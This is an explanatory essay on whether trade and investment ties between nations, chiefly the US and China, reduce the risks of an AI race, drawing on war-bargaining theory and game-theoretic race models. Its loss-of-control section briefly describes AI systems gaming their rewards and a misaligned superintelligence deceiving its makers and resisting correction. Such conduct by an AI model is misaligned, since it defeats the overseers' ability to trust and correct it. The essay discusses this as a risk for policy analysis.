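# Does economic interdependence among nations reduce the risks of advanced AI?

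## The claim and the risks it is about

Countries are economically interdependent when each would be significantly worse off without the trade, investment or supply links between them. Writers have argued since the eighteenth century that such ties make countries less willing to fight. Some now extend the argument to artificial intelligence, hoping that countries that profit from one another's AI industries will feel less pressure to race towards the most powerful systems and will find it easier to agree on how to build them safely. Sceptics reply that dependence gives a rival leverage, and that two countries cannot split a military advantage as they would split a profit.

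Montesquieu held in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) that commerce naturally leads to peace because two nations that trade come to need each other, one having an interest in buying and the other in selling. Immanuel Kant wrote in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that the spirit of commerce "sooner or later takes hold of every nation" and cannot coexist with war. He expected money to move governments toward peace where morality had failed. The British journalist Norman Angell turned the idea into an argument about profit in *The Great Illusion* (1910). He reasoned that in an economy that runs on credit and contracts, a conqueror who seizes a neighbour's wealth destroys much of it and damages banks at home. Angell claimed that war would be unprofitable, which is a weaker claim than that it would not happen, but many readers lost the distinction once Europe's trading partners went to war in 1914.

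None of the three had to account for a prize that might free the winner from needing trading partners. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a future in which machines take over mining, manufacturing and farming, states become self-sufficient, diplomacy through trade becomes less effective, and preparation for war grows. The scenario proves nothing, but it shows where the AI case may differ from the older one.

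### Where AI stands in late 2026

Two hypothetical kinds of AI dominate the debate. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as capable people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Developers pursue both with large amounts of compute, the computing power used to train and run AI, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts estimated a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecasts have since shortened quickly. Many experts now expect AGI within a decade, and a few say it has already arrived.

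The same authors explain why a small lead could matter a lot. AI systems already do much of the engineering that goes into new AI systems. If each generation speeds up work on the next, progress could keep accelerating in what researchers call an intelligence explosion, and a country that starts a few months ahead might finish far ahead.

The United States leads in AI, with China second. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American "frontier champions" with a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers. The size of the American lead depends on the measure. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, every frontier model from 2023 to about the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. The US government's Center for AI Standards and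 Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run newspaper China Daily, measures the gap in performance instead and puts it at around 3 per cent. These figures need not conflict, since a model can trail by a few points on a test and still take most of a year to make them up. The gap can widen as well as narrow. In September, *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), from the Associated Press, described China as closing in, after Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, had ranked third in the world in July. By late November Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, was warning of a lag of up to nine months.

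Close commercial competition is not yet a race to superintelligence. An AI race here means a competition to reach a given level of AI first, in which each side is tempted to cut safety work to save time. Donald Trump has declared that whoever wins AI wins, and in 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues find much less sign of racing in China. They do not see the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and China does not, in public at least, act as though it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is more guarded in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), which finds that AGI is rising among Beijing's priorities but has not become the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley. If that is right, a full race has not begun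 and could still be prevented. The two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks.

### The chain of reasoning

The claim is that economic ties make governments less hostile to each other, because each country would lose more if relations broke down and has a stake in the other's success. Less hostile governments would mind less if the other country reached AGI first, so they would race less hard and leave more time for safety work. They would also find it easier to accept common safety rules.

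The philosopher Nick Bostrom comes close to making the full argument that economic interdependence reduces AI risk. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that companies building AGI sell shares to investors and governments worldwide, including strategic rivals. Bostrom argues that this would give rivals an alternative to resentment and open hostility, which might, "on the margin", make them less willing to run a risky race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, similarly say that cooperation in general may lower the risk of military escalation to the extent that it builds trust and benefits the participants.

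Economic interdependence could restrain countries in two ways: they would lose trade in a rupture, and they have a stake in each other's success. The prospect of losing a lot of trade deters acts that would break it off, chiefly war and embargo. It will not slow a government's investment in AGI unless that government expects its partner to retaliate, because training a more powerful model does not itself interrupt trade. Restraint on racing therefore has to come mainly from the stake in a rival's success, which requires a country to expect to gain something it values even if its rival reaches AGI first.

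States may also race to build advanced AI without being hostile to each other. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states compete because no higher authority protects them, even if they have no desire to dominate anyone. A government in that position watches its relative gains (how much it gains compared with a rival) and might keep racing even against a country it likes.

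States may be able to agree on AI safety without trading with each other. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state gains when a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has reason to share what it learns about preventing that. As a precedent, they cite the United States giving the Soviet Union information during the Cold War about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The two countries traded very little. Anyone who argues that interdependence helps states agree on safety therefore has to show that economic ties add something to the fear of accidents both sides would have anyway. CNAS recommends that Washington open diplomatic channels with China on AI and also keep American resources and technology from aiding Chinese AI. That combination makes sense only if talks can go forward while some economic ties shrink.

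### Four kinds of tie

Trade in goods is the most familiar economic tie. If it stops, exporters lose sales and buyers pay more, though most find other partners in time. Supply-chain dependence can cause harm much faster, because a factory that loses one input may have to shut. A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, whose disputed status already raises fears of a war between China and the United States. Such a supplier is a chokepoint, because buyers cannot quickly replace it and whoever controls it can cut them off.

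Cross-border investment lets a country profit from a rival's success more directly than any other economic tie does. A Chinese fund with shares in an American AI company would earn more when the company did well. But the American government could freeze or seize those shares, so much of the detail in Bostrom's proposal is about making expropriation difficult.

Access to AI services, the newest of the four, means that a hospital or ministry in one country rents a model that runs in another. The benefit spreads quickly, but the supplier can cut off access within hours. By contrast, anyone may download an open model's files and run them. Chinese firms, unable to buy the best chips, have put their effort into dozens of open models, according to the German broadcaster DW. A country that runs a downloaded copy benefits from Chinese AI while giving China little leverage over it. Technological diffusion,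 the spread of a technology from its inventor to others, can therefore happen with hardly any interdependence.

Any of these ties can be lopsided. A small country might sell half of its exports to a large neighbour, with those goods making up two per cent of the neighbour's imports. Both countries record the same value of trade, so total trade figures do not reveal the imbalance. If the trade stopped, the small country would fall into a slump, while the neighbour would look for another seller. This is asymmetric dependence, a tie that one side could break at much lower cost than the other. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, credits the economist Albert Hirschman with the founding insight, in 1945, that a large state can steer commerce towards smaller partners and then turn their dependence into political power. In such a pair, the economic cost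 of breaking the tie restrains mainly the weaker side.

### The risks at stake

Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers of a race to AGI: a country could lose the race, the race could trigger a war, or people could lose control of the AI. They treat cutting safety work to save time as one of the main routes to the third danger. It deserves separate attention here because relations between governments could most plausibly change the outcome at that point.

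AI could lead to war in several ways. Faster military AI leaves leaders less time to decide in a crisis. Nobody can count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so two governments may each believe they would win. A state might also attack early because it fears that a rival's AI will soon be able to find its submarines or shoot down its missiles. Rendall and colleagues also see reasons for doubt, since policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. The old argument about trade applies most directly to the risk of war, because war would destroy the trade.

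A country that loses the race risks being dominated by the winner, but analysts disagree about how large that risk is. CNAS argues that AGI would not by itself make a state dominant, because the state would have to apply it to valuable tasks at a tolerable cost and would sometimes fail. The political scientist James Fearon, in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, contends that even a state with AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed equal, because decoys, concealment and other delivery systems would defeat a disarming strike. Karl Mueller adds in the same volume that leaders act on what they believe, so a mistaken fear of such a strike could still provoke an attack. Economic ties address only part of the risk of domination. Shares in the winning company would bring the loser income but would not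 stop the winner from using its power.

Loss of control begins with the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI pursue the goals its designers intend. Developers train AI partly by rewarding it for desired results, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would have reason to deceive its makers and resist correction. Rendall and colleagues argue that racing makes the problem worse by shortening the time for safety research, diverting money from it and encouraging secrecy. They quote a warning from Hendrycks and colleagues that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind a rival. If the economic claim holds, a country with a stake in its rival's success would find falling behind easier to bear.

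Sarah Kreps, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that a faster and more open advance could be safer than a slower one. She sees the main danger as a long, uncertain period before AGI in which states misjudge one another. On this view, economic ties would help if they let each side see what the other was building, whether or not they slowed development.

Trade can do little about several of the risks. A laboratory with no foreign rival could still make a technical error in alignment and release a system it cannot control. Terrorists could use AI to make biological weapons. A government that won the race could turn the technology on its own citizens. Much of the pressure to hurry also comes from competition between companies. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other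 between two superpowers. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, offers evidence of the race among companies in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. As of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each said in a policy that it might relax its safeguards if others did. Outside testers had days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Brundage allows that better procedures explain some of the change. All three companies are American-owned, so more trade between the United States and China would give none of them a reason to wait for the others. It could help only indirectly, if calmer relations let the two governments agree on rules that bound every laboratory.

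The evidence on this claim includes theories of why trade might restrain or provoke war, game models of AI races in which competitors hold stakes in one another, statistics on trade and conflict, experiments on hostility, and histories of trading partners that fought or made peace. More recent material covers the splitting of the world economy into blocs, the chip trade under export controls (government rules that forbid or license sales abroad), attempts at common AI rules, proposals to share ownership or benefits, and projections of how automation might change trade. Nobody has observed a completed race to superintelligence, so any estimate of how trade would affect one rests on analogy or assumption. Most of the historical record concerns wars in which nothing like superintelligence was at stake. The models and projections do include it, but they depend on assumptions about how governments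 would behave.

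## Why trade could prevent war, and why it could cause it

Fighting destroys wealth, so two governments that both knew how a war would end would do better to divide whatever they were quarrelling over in line with that result. In 1995, James Fearon gave two main reasons why they might fail to. Each government may misstate its strength or its fear of war to get better terms, so that the other misjudges it. Or the two may understand each other well but be unable to guarantee that they will keep the bargain once one of them has grown stronger. Trade can help with the problem of hidden information, because it makes a misjudgement more damaging and can make threats easier to interpret, but it can make the problem of commitment worse, because a country that relies on a rival's goods has to trust the rival not to exploit that dependence later.

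### How trade could keep the peace

The opportunity cost of war is what a country gives up by fighting, including the trade and investment it would have kept in peace. A leader who foresees that loss will concede more in negotiations to avoid it. War usually interrupts trade severely. In a study of the years 1870 to 1997 by Reuven Glick and Alan Taylor, cited in *Trade policy in the shadow of war* (Thoenig, 2024), trade between enemies fell by 85 per cent and their trade with neutral countries fell by 12 per cent. Trade took about ten years to recover. But some trade can survive. Russia was still Ukraine's largest trading partner in 2016, two years after their conflict began.

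Lost trade usually makes up a much smaller part of a war's cost than death and destruction. Glick and Taylor put the cost of the Second World War to the average belligerent at 6.6 per cent of its permanent GDP, and estimated that lost trade, worth 2.5 per cent, raised the cost by roughly a third. A government willing to accept the deaths and destruction is unlikely to be deterred by the lost trade as well, so trade should matter most when leaders are close to undecided about going to war.

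*Investing in the Peace* (2001), by Erik Gartzke, Quan Li and Charles Boehmer, explains how economic ties can prevent war through costly signalling, which helps a government judge whether its rival would fight. A government in a dispute wants its rival to believe that it would fight, but any government can say so. If the country depends on foreign capital, a serious threat frightens investors, who sell its shares and currency and charge it more to borrow. A government that was bluffing would be reluctant to accept these losses, so the rival can take the threat seriously and settle without a fight. This requires investors who are free to withdraw their money and a government that cares when they do, so capital controls like China's weaken the signal. The rival also learns only about the government's resolve, not about what a secret AI laboratory has built.

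Trade also gives companies with customers or factories in a rival country a reason to press their own government for restraint, while arms makers may press the other way. *The Fragmentation Paradox* (Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig, 2025) includes this lobbying in a model of diplomacy where leaders weigh company profits alongside public welfare. War lowers profits overall, so lobbying makes a settlement more likely, unless the industries that gain from war have more influence than those that gain from peace. AI developers may have both incentives, since the same company can sell to consumers abroad and to the defence ministry at home.

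*Producing Security* (Stephen Brooks, 2005) argues that conquering a rich economy is less profitable than it once was, because multinational companies have spread the production of advanced goods over many countries. An invader who took one of those countries would capture only part of the supply chain and would probably lose the foreign designers, suppliers and customers that made it valuable. The argument is weaker for oil or farmland, which an invader can exploit without much foreign help. It also does not apply to wars that governments fight for reasons other than profit. Such reasons could lead China to invade Taiwan, which it claimed long before the island made advanced chips.

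### How dependence could cause conflict

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), Albert Hirschman argued that a state gains leverage over partners that depend on its trade. He called this the influence effect. He also described a supply effect, in which a state uses trade to obtain and stockpile what it would need in a war, and steers its purchases towards reliable partners. Barry Eichengreen, writing on interest.co.nz, sees the supply effect today in the drive for self-sufficiency in semiconductors and the stockpiling of rare earths.

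The economists Ernest Liu and David Yang have tested Hirschman's predictions on recent data. They measure the imbalance in how much two countries depend on each other's exports, giving more weight to goods that are hard to replace. According to the Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025), they find that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than its economic size would suggest. Unequal dependence need not lead to war. Mayer and colleagues note that countries negotiate more when Liu and Yang's measure is higher, which fits the idea that a state with leverage can often get what it wants without fighting.

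Hirschman thought mainly about pairs of countries, while Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, study the networks that carry money, information and goods around the world. They argue that large networks tend to concentrate connections in a few hubs. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye had expected many hubs, which would leave countries about equally dependent on one another. Farrell and Newman argue that a state with authority over a hub can use it against others, either by watching what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or by shutting an opponent out (the "chokepoint effect").

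A state has this power only if the hub falls under its jurisdiction and its laws and agencies can compel the companies that run it. In financial messaging, the system through which banks arrange transfers, the United States and its allies could both collect information and cut other countries off. On the internet, the United States could collect information but lacked the domestic institutions to order other countries off the network. Similarly, if a government's companies rent AI models to the world, its ability to read foreign users' requests or end their access would depend on its powers over those companies as well as on their market share.

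Kenneth Waltz regarded interdependence as mutual vulnerability. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he argued that states try to control what they depend on or to become less dependent. Most do this by stockpiling or by building their own industries. In a harsher version, which the review essay *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* attributes to realist theory, a state may seize the resources and markets it needs to become self-sufficient, so more trade creates more points of friction.

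Waltz also held that states watch their relative gains, since a rival that gains more from a deal could spend the difference on weapons. *Interstate Conflict and International Trade* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2025) models this formally, with two countries that trade now and may later fight over part of their output. The smaller country gains proportionally more from trade because it gets access to a much larger market, and it spends a larger share of its gain on arms. The larger country remains richer and stronger, but its lead shrinks, and if the two differ enough in size, its loss of power can outweigh its gain from trade. An American official who opposes sharing AI with a smaller economy could therefore be reasoning correctly even if the deal would make both countries richer.

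### Why expected trade may matter more than current trade

Dale Copeland tries to reconcile the two traditions in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015). Contributors to an H-Diplo/ISSF scholars' roundtable explain that, in his theory, the effect of dependence on the risk of war varies with how a state expects trade and investment to develop. A highly dependent state that expects open markets to last has good reason to keep the peace, because trade will continue to make it richer and stronger. Another state could be equally dependent, with identical current trade figures, but expect its partners to cut it off. Because that state expects to decline, it may start a crisis to protect its access to raw materials and markets while it is still strong.

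The theory predicts that the danger of war is greatest when a country depends heavily on trade that it expects to lose to an embargo. A country that depended little on the trade would not be hurt much, and one that trusted its supplier would have no reason to act. A threat to restrict trade can therefore provoke the conflict it was supposed to deter, while a believable promise of continued supply can calm a rival without military measures. Copeland applied this theory to great-power crises from the 1790s to the end of the Cold War.

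Roberto Bonfatti and Kevin O'Rourke reach a similar result in a formal model that Garfinkel and Syropoulos summarise. An established power and a fast-growing rival compete over a prize. Ordinarily the established power has the motive to attack early, because the rival cannot promise not to use its future strength. But the rival may need an imported resource for its weapons and its consumers, and the established power could cut off that import with a blockade in a war. If the rival expects to need much more of the import as it grows, it expects its military position to worsen, and it becomes the one with a reason to strike first.

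*An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) traces the problem further back, to limits on a country's ability to invest. If a stronger state can hold back a weaker one's investment, the weaker state may prefer war even while it is growing stronger, when the usual advice would be to wait. The paper finds that the danger is greater where institutions do little to restrain the stronger state and the weaker one has only a small sphere of influence. Controls on the equipment a country needs to build an AI industry are closer to this situation than ordinary tariffs are.

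Copeland's theory is hard to test because nobody can observe expectations directly. Historians have to infer them from letters and minutes, already knowing whether war followed. Governments also become pessimistic about trade when relations worsen for other reasons, so pessimism and war may share a cause.

### A model of trade and diplomacy

Thoenig combines the opportunity cost of war with Fearon's problem of hidden information. The model starts with a dispute between two countries and does not explain its origin. Each leader cares about national consumption and about a "geopolitical" good, such as territory or prestige, which one side can concede to the other. Everyone can work out how far consumption would fall in a war, but each leader also has private information about how the war would go for them.

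The leaders then bargain. Each announces how much war would hurt, and the one who announces the higher cost pays the other half the difference. Both are tempted to understate their costs so as to pay less or receive more. If the two announced costs add up to less than zero, meaning that on paper the countries would gain from war between them, talks collapse and they fight, although both leaders know that peace would leave them better off in total. Leaving aside any taste for war or peace in itself, the probability of a settlement is

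*s* = ((*C*₁ + *C*₂) / *η*)²

up to a maximum of 1. *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the two countries' opportunity costs of war, as percentages of consumption, and *η* measures how much private information the leaders hold. The concession that country 1 can expect to make is (*C*₁ − *C*₂) / 2.

A country that reduces its dependence on trade can gain bargaining power but make war more likely. Suppose that war would cost country 1 ten per cent of its consumption and country 2 eight per cent, and that *η* is 20. The chance of peace is (18/20)², or 81 per cent, and country 1 can expect to concede the equivalent of 1 per cent of its consumption. If country 1 then reduces its dependence so that the costs fall to 8.5 and 7.5 per cent, its expected concession halves, but the chance of peace drops to 64 per cent.

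The model also separates trade with the rival from trade with everyone else. Under Thoenig's estimates of war damage, each percentage point of spending on the rival's goods adds almost half a point to the combined cost of war. Each point of spending on goods from neutral countries subtracts about a twentieth of a point, because those goods cushion consumers when war damages production at home. South Africa and Angola spend a larger share on each other's goods than India and Pakistan do, but they also import far more from neutral countries. Thoenig calculates a 61 per cent chance that they would settle a serious dispute peacefully, compared with 73 per cent for India and Pakistan. These figures are not forecasts, because they set national feeling to zero for both pairs, which is unrealistic for India and Pakistan.

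The result about neutral countries depends on war leaving most trade with them intact. If a blockade raised the cost of that trade by more than the war reduced productivity at home, the sign in Thoenig's formula would flip, and trade with neutrals would favour peace too. In an extension of their own model, Garfinkel and Syropoulos similarly find that trade with a neutral country can improve the prospects of peace if war would be severe enough to stop all trade. A war over Taiwan might close the sea lanes of East Asia, so it could well be such a case.

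### Does de-risking make war more likely?

De-risking means deliberately reducing dependence on a possible adversary for selected goods without ending all trade. Mayer and colleagues extend Thoenig's model to include supply chains, through which a shortage in one industry raises costs in others, and apply it to a broad American tariff on China. They assume a conventional war that cuts output by 13 per cent in both countries. On these assumptions, the opportunity cost of war to the United States peaked in 2014 at 14.4 per cent of consumption, with trade accounting for only about 1.3 percentage points of that.

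Growing trade between 1995 and the mid-2010s increased how much the United States and China together would lose from a war, which favoured peace. It also shifted bargaining power towards China. In the mid-1990s, China could expect to make concessions worth 0.2 per cent of American consumption to keep the peace, but by 2015 it no longer had to. This shift gives the United States a reason to reduce its dependence on China even if war never comes.

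In the model, raising the cost of selling Chinese goods to the United States by 25 per cent lowers the probability of settling a dispute by about 3 percentage points. Small changes in trade have a visible effect because the formula squares the combined cost, so a 1.5 per cent fall in that cost lowers the probability by about 3 per cent. Without any risk of war, the best additional American tariff on Chinese goods would be 13 per cent, since a large country can use tariffs to push down the price of its imports. Allowing for the risk of war reduces the best tariff to 8 per cent.

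That advice depends on Mayer and colleagues' assumption that in 2018 the two countries were certain to settle any dispute peacefully. They say that diplomats and intelligence agencies would be better placed to estimate that probability. When they assume that war is more likely, the case for de-risking improves, because a country that expects war wants it to cost less. The best tariff returns to 13 per cent once the chance of a peaceful settlement falls below 60 per cent. People who agree about how trade works may therefore still disagree about de-risking because they differ on how likely war already is.

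The calculation leaves out nuclear weapons and deaths. If leaders expected a nuclear exchange, 1.3 points of lost trade would hardly affect their decision. The model fits a limited conventional war better, and probably fits a blockade better still, because lost trade would be a larger share of the total harm.

### Trade, arms and the length of a rivalry

Countries also arm before they negotiate, but the models of Thoenig and of Mayer and colleagues leave this out or treat it as fixed. Garfinkel and Syropoulos show that trade can raise or lower military spending. If two rivals buy from each other, a country that arms heavily and takes disputed resources reduces what its partner can produce, which raises the price of its own imports, so each has a reason to limit its arming. If the rivals instead sell the same product to third countries, each gains when the other produces less, so arming becomes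 more attractive. American and Chinese companies compete to sell AI around the world, which looks more like the second case than the first.

World demand can also raise the value of a disputed resource. In another of their examples, two countries contest some land and export goods that take a lot of land to produce. Opening to trade makes land more valuable, so both countries arm more to get it, and the extra arms can cost them more than they gain from trade. By the same logic, a boom in demand for AI chips could make control of the places that produce them more worth fighting for.

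In *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace*, Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2025) ask when peace lasts between two countries that hide nothing from each other. The countries dispute a resource over two periods. In each period they can settle and trade, but a settlement covers only that period, so they may have to arm again for the next one. War destroys part of the resource and ends the trade, but the winner takes what is left and never has to arm against that rival again.

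If war is destructive enough, peace is stable no matter how little the countries gain from trade. Large gains may then allow them to disarm as well. If war is only moderately destructive, peace can depend on trade. Countries that make very different goods gain enough from exchange to keep the peace, whatever their relative size. If their goods are close substitutes, peace holds only if one country is much larger than the other. Evenly matched rivals gain the most from trading, but they also spend the most on arms, so both would be tempted to seek a victory that ended this spending. Caring more about the future makes peace harder to sustain here, because the savings from victory come later.

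Advanced AI could make war more attractive and trade less valuable. If governments believed that superintelligence would settle their rivalry for good, they would expect winning to bring the lasting relief from competition that makes war attractive in the model. Automation might also reduce the gains from trade by making national economies more alike in what they can produce. In the model, countries limit arming because guns use up resources that could have gone to consumers. This would limit an AI race less, because a country that invests in AI also expects to become richer.

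### How much a chance of winning is worth

Few governments say what they would pay for a better chance of winning a war. Alekseev and Lin (2025) infer it from military budgets in *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict*, a study of dual-use goods, which have both military and civilian uses. They assume that a government spends on defence until the last dollar spent is worth as much to it as a dollar left with households. If we know how much that last dollar improves the odds of winning, we can calculate how much the government values winning.

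They suppose that each side's chance of winning depends on its military strength relative to the other's, with diminishing returns. From the way Western military spending followed the Eastern bloc's during and after the Cold War, they conclude that the chance depends on roughly the square root of strength, so a country four times as strong as its rival would win two times out of three. Using 2018 budgets and estimates of existing arsenals, they calculate that the United States valued winning a conflict with China at 2.5 times its annual GDP. In a simplified example, if another billion dollars of weapons raises the chance of winning by one in 50,000, a government that thinks the money well spent must value victory at 50 trillion dollars or more, and 50 trillion dollars is about 2.5 times US GDP in 2018.

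The figure is an upper estimate. It falls to 1.8 times GDP if one leaves out allies, and to 0.36 times if one ignores existing arsenals as well. Existing arsenals raise the figure because one more dollar changes the odds very little when a country is already heavily armed, so only an enormous prize would justify spending it. The calculation also treats the whole American defence budget as preparation for a contest with China, though the United States arms against other countries too. It further assumes that the budget results from careful weighing rather than habit or lobbying.

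On the upper estimate, raising the chance of winning by one percentage point is worth 2.5 per cent of a year's GDP. That is nearly twice the share of consumption that Mayer and colleagues expect the United States to lose through disrupted trade in a war with China. The comparison is rough because the two models count costs over different periods, but it suggests why a government might give up profitable trade for a small military advantage. Alekseev and Lin find that export taxes imposed by the United States alone would improve its military strength relative to China's by only 1.7 per cent, and that support for domestic industry would improve it by about five times as much as trade policy would.

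### Would trade in AI chips favour peace?

Trade restrains war best when two countries depend on each other about equally. In the formula for settling disputes, the chance of peace depends on how much the two countries together would lose in a war, so a lopsided tie at first restrains them as well as an even one with the same total. But the more dependent country has to make concessions to keep the peace, which gives it a reason to find other suppliers or make the goods itself, and the total falls as it does so. The trade in advanced AI chips is lopsided in this way. Chinese developers need the chips far more than American designers need Chinese customers, and China is trying to replace them. China's hold on rare earths gives it leverage in return, so the wider relationship is more even than the chip trade alone.

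For trade to prevent war, both sides must also expect it to last. The United States banned sales of its most advanced AI chips to China in 2022, which gave Chinese buyers good reason to doubt that any supply they still had would continue. In Copeland's theory, such doubt is dangerous while a country still depends on the trade. Export controls also lower the opportunity cost of war, because chips that China is not allowed to buy give it no reason to spare the factories that make them. Brooks's argument still holds, since an invader of Taiwan would struggle to run those factories without foreign machines and materials. But a government that cared about relative gains might accept the factories' destruction if its rival needed them more.

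The goods traded should have little military use, because otherwise each sale that gives the buyer more to lose from war may also strengthen its army. Alekseev and Lin illustrate this trade-off with American chip exports. They suppose that of each dollar of chips sold to China, roughly 20 cents' worth ends up with the Chinese military and 10 cents' worth returns to American buyers inside electronics. Taxing the exports hurts both groups, and as relations worsen, a government becomes more willing to hurt its own buyers in order to hurt the other country's military. They consider most semiconductors fairly easy to stockpile or replace with civilian versions, but allow that Nvidia's AI chips may be a chokepoint for innovation. A data centre full of these chips can train a model for a bank or an air force, and an exporter has little means of telling which. Clothing, food and household appliances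 have much less military use, so the trade that does most to discourage a war between the United States and China may have little to do with AI.

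## What models of an AI race say about shared stakes

Even if trade prevents wars, it might not slow a race to build powerful AI. Researchers have studied such races with game theory, the mathematical analysis of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They assign values to winning, losing and causing a disaster, and look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor could do better by changing only its own choice. The best-known models leave out trade and cross-border shareholdings, but they include how much each competitor minds losing, and a stake in the rival's success would change that.

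### The basic race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

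The value of *µ* sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If *µ* is 10, a weak team can rarely overtake a strong one by abandoning precautions, because abandoning all of them adds only one point to its score. If *µ* is 0.5, a reckless team can beat any careful one.

A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. The term *e*, called enmity, is how much a team loses when a rival safely wins. When *e* is 0, a team does not care who builds the AI, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

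The effect of enmity is easiest to see when everyone knows everyone's capability. Suppose the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ and chooses a safety level of *s*. To catch up, the runner-up would have to lower its own safety level to *s* − Δ, which is also its expected payoff from winning. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the level of enmity. These payoffs are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so the leader can choose that safety level, up to the maximum of 1, without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. With a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 and causes a disaster half the time. If enmity falls to 0.3, the leader can take full precautions.

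The calculation changes when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. A small cut in safety, *ε*, raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning in a rival's place is worth *se*. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway. The gain equals the loss when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). In a third version, each team knows only its own capability *x* and chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so more capable teams are more careful.

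With *µ* set to 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0% | 47% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 20% | 58% | 45% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every column, but it achieves less when there are more teams. When nobody knows any capability, five teams with an enmity of 0.4 are as dangerous as two teams with an enmity of 1. Better relations between two governments might therefore do little if half a dozen companies kept competing. Extra teams add to the danger except when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against more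 rivals.

### Does the risk disappear at zero enmity?

If teams know everything or nothing about one another's capabilities, the risk falls to zero as enmity does. If each team knows only its own, the formula gives two teams with *µ* at 1 a one-in-three chance of disaster, however small enmity becomes. When enmity is exactly zero, it is an equilibrium for every team to take full precautions, since a team that cut corners would add risk and gain nothing by winning. The slightest enmity upsets this equilibrium, because a weak team, which was unlikely to win anyway, loses almost nothing by cutting corners, and stronger teams then give up some safety to stay ahead of it. As enmity shrinks, the teams' scores bunch together and an ever smaller cut in safety is enough to overtake a rival, so teams still have a reason to make one.

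This leftover risk depends on the highest score always winning. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which luck also matters, so a better score only raises the chance of winning. In this model, safety becomes complete as enmity approaches zero, even if each state knows only its own capability. Both models assume that full precautions remove all danger, which may not be true of superintelligence.

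Economic ties are unlikely to eliminate enmity, so the effect of a partial reduction matters. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race can become extremely dangerous even at low enmity if a small lead nearly decides who wins, or if the loser's tests can cause a disaster as easily as the winner's. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models when states deploy risky technology, is more encouraging. It finds that if rivals are only moderately adversarial, the one behind does not use the technology unless it catches up with the leader.

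### How shared profits would lower enmity

Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust between nations, sharing discoveries, merging into joint projects or agreeing on common aims. They do not mention trade or shareholdings, but both would fit into their model. If the prize is pure profit and the loser gets nothing, enmity is 1. If each competitor then buys a fraction *k* of the other's profits, the winner keeps 1 − *k* and the loser receives *k*, so enmity relative to what the winner keeps becomes 1 − *k*/(1 − *k*). A holding of 10 per cent lowers it to 0.89, and one of 30 per cent to 0.57. At 50 per cent it reaches zero, because each side earns the same whoever wins.

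If two teams know each other's capabilities and *µ* is 1, holdings of 30 per cent would cut the chance of disaster from 67 to 46 per cent. Trade could work similarly if the losing country expected to buy AI services cheaply from the winner or to sell more to the winner's growing economy, but those gains are harder to predict than a dividend.

### A worked illustration

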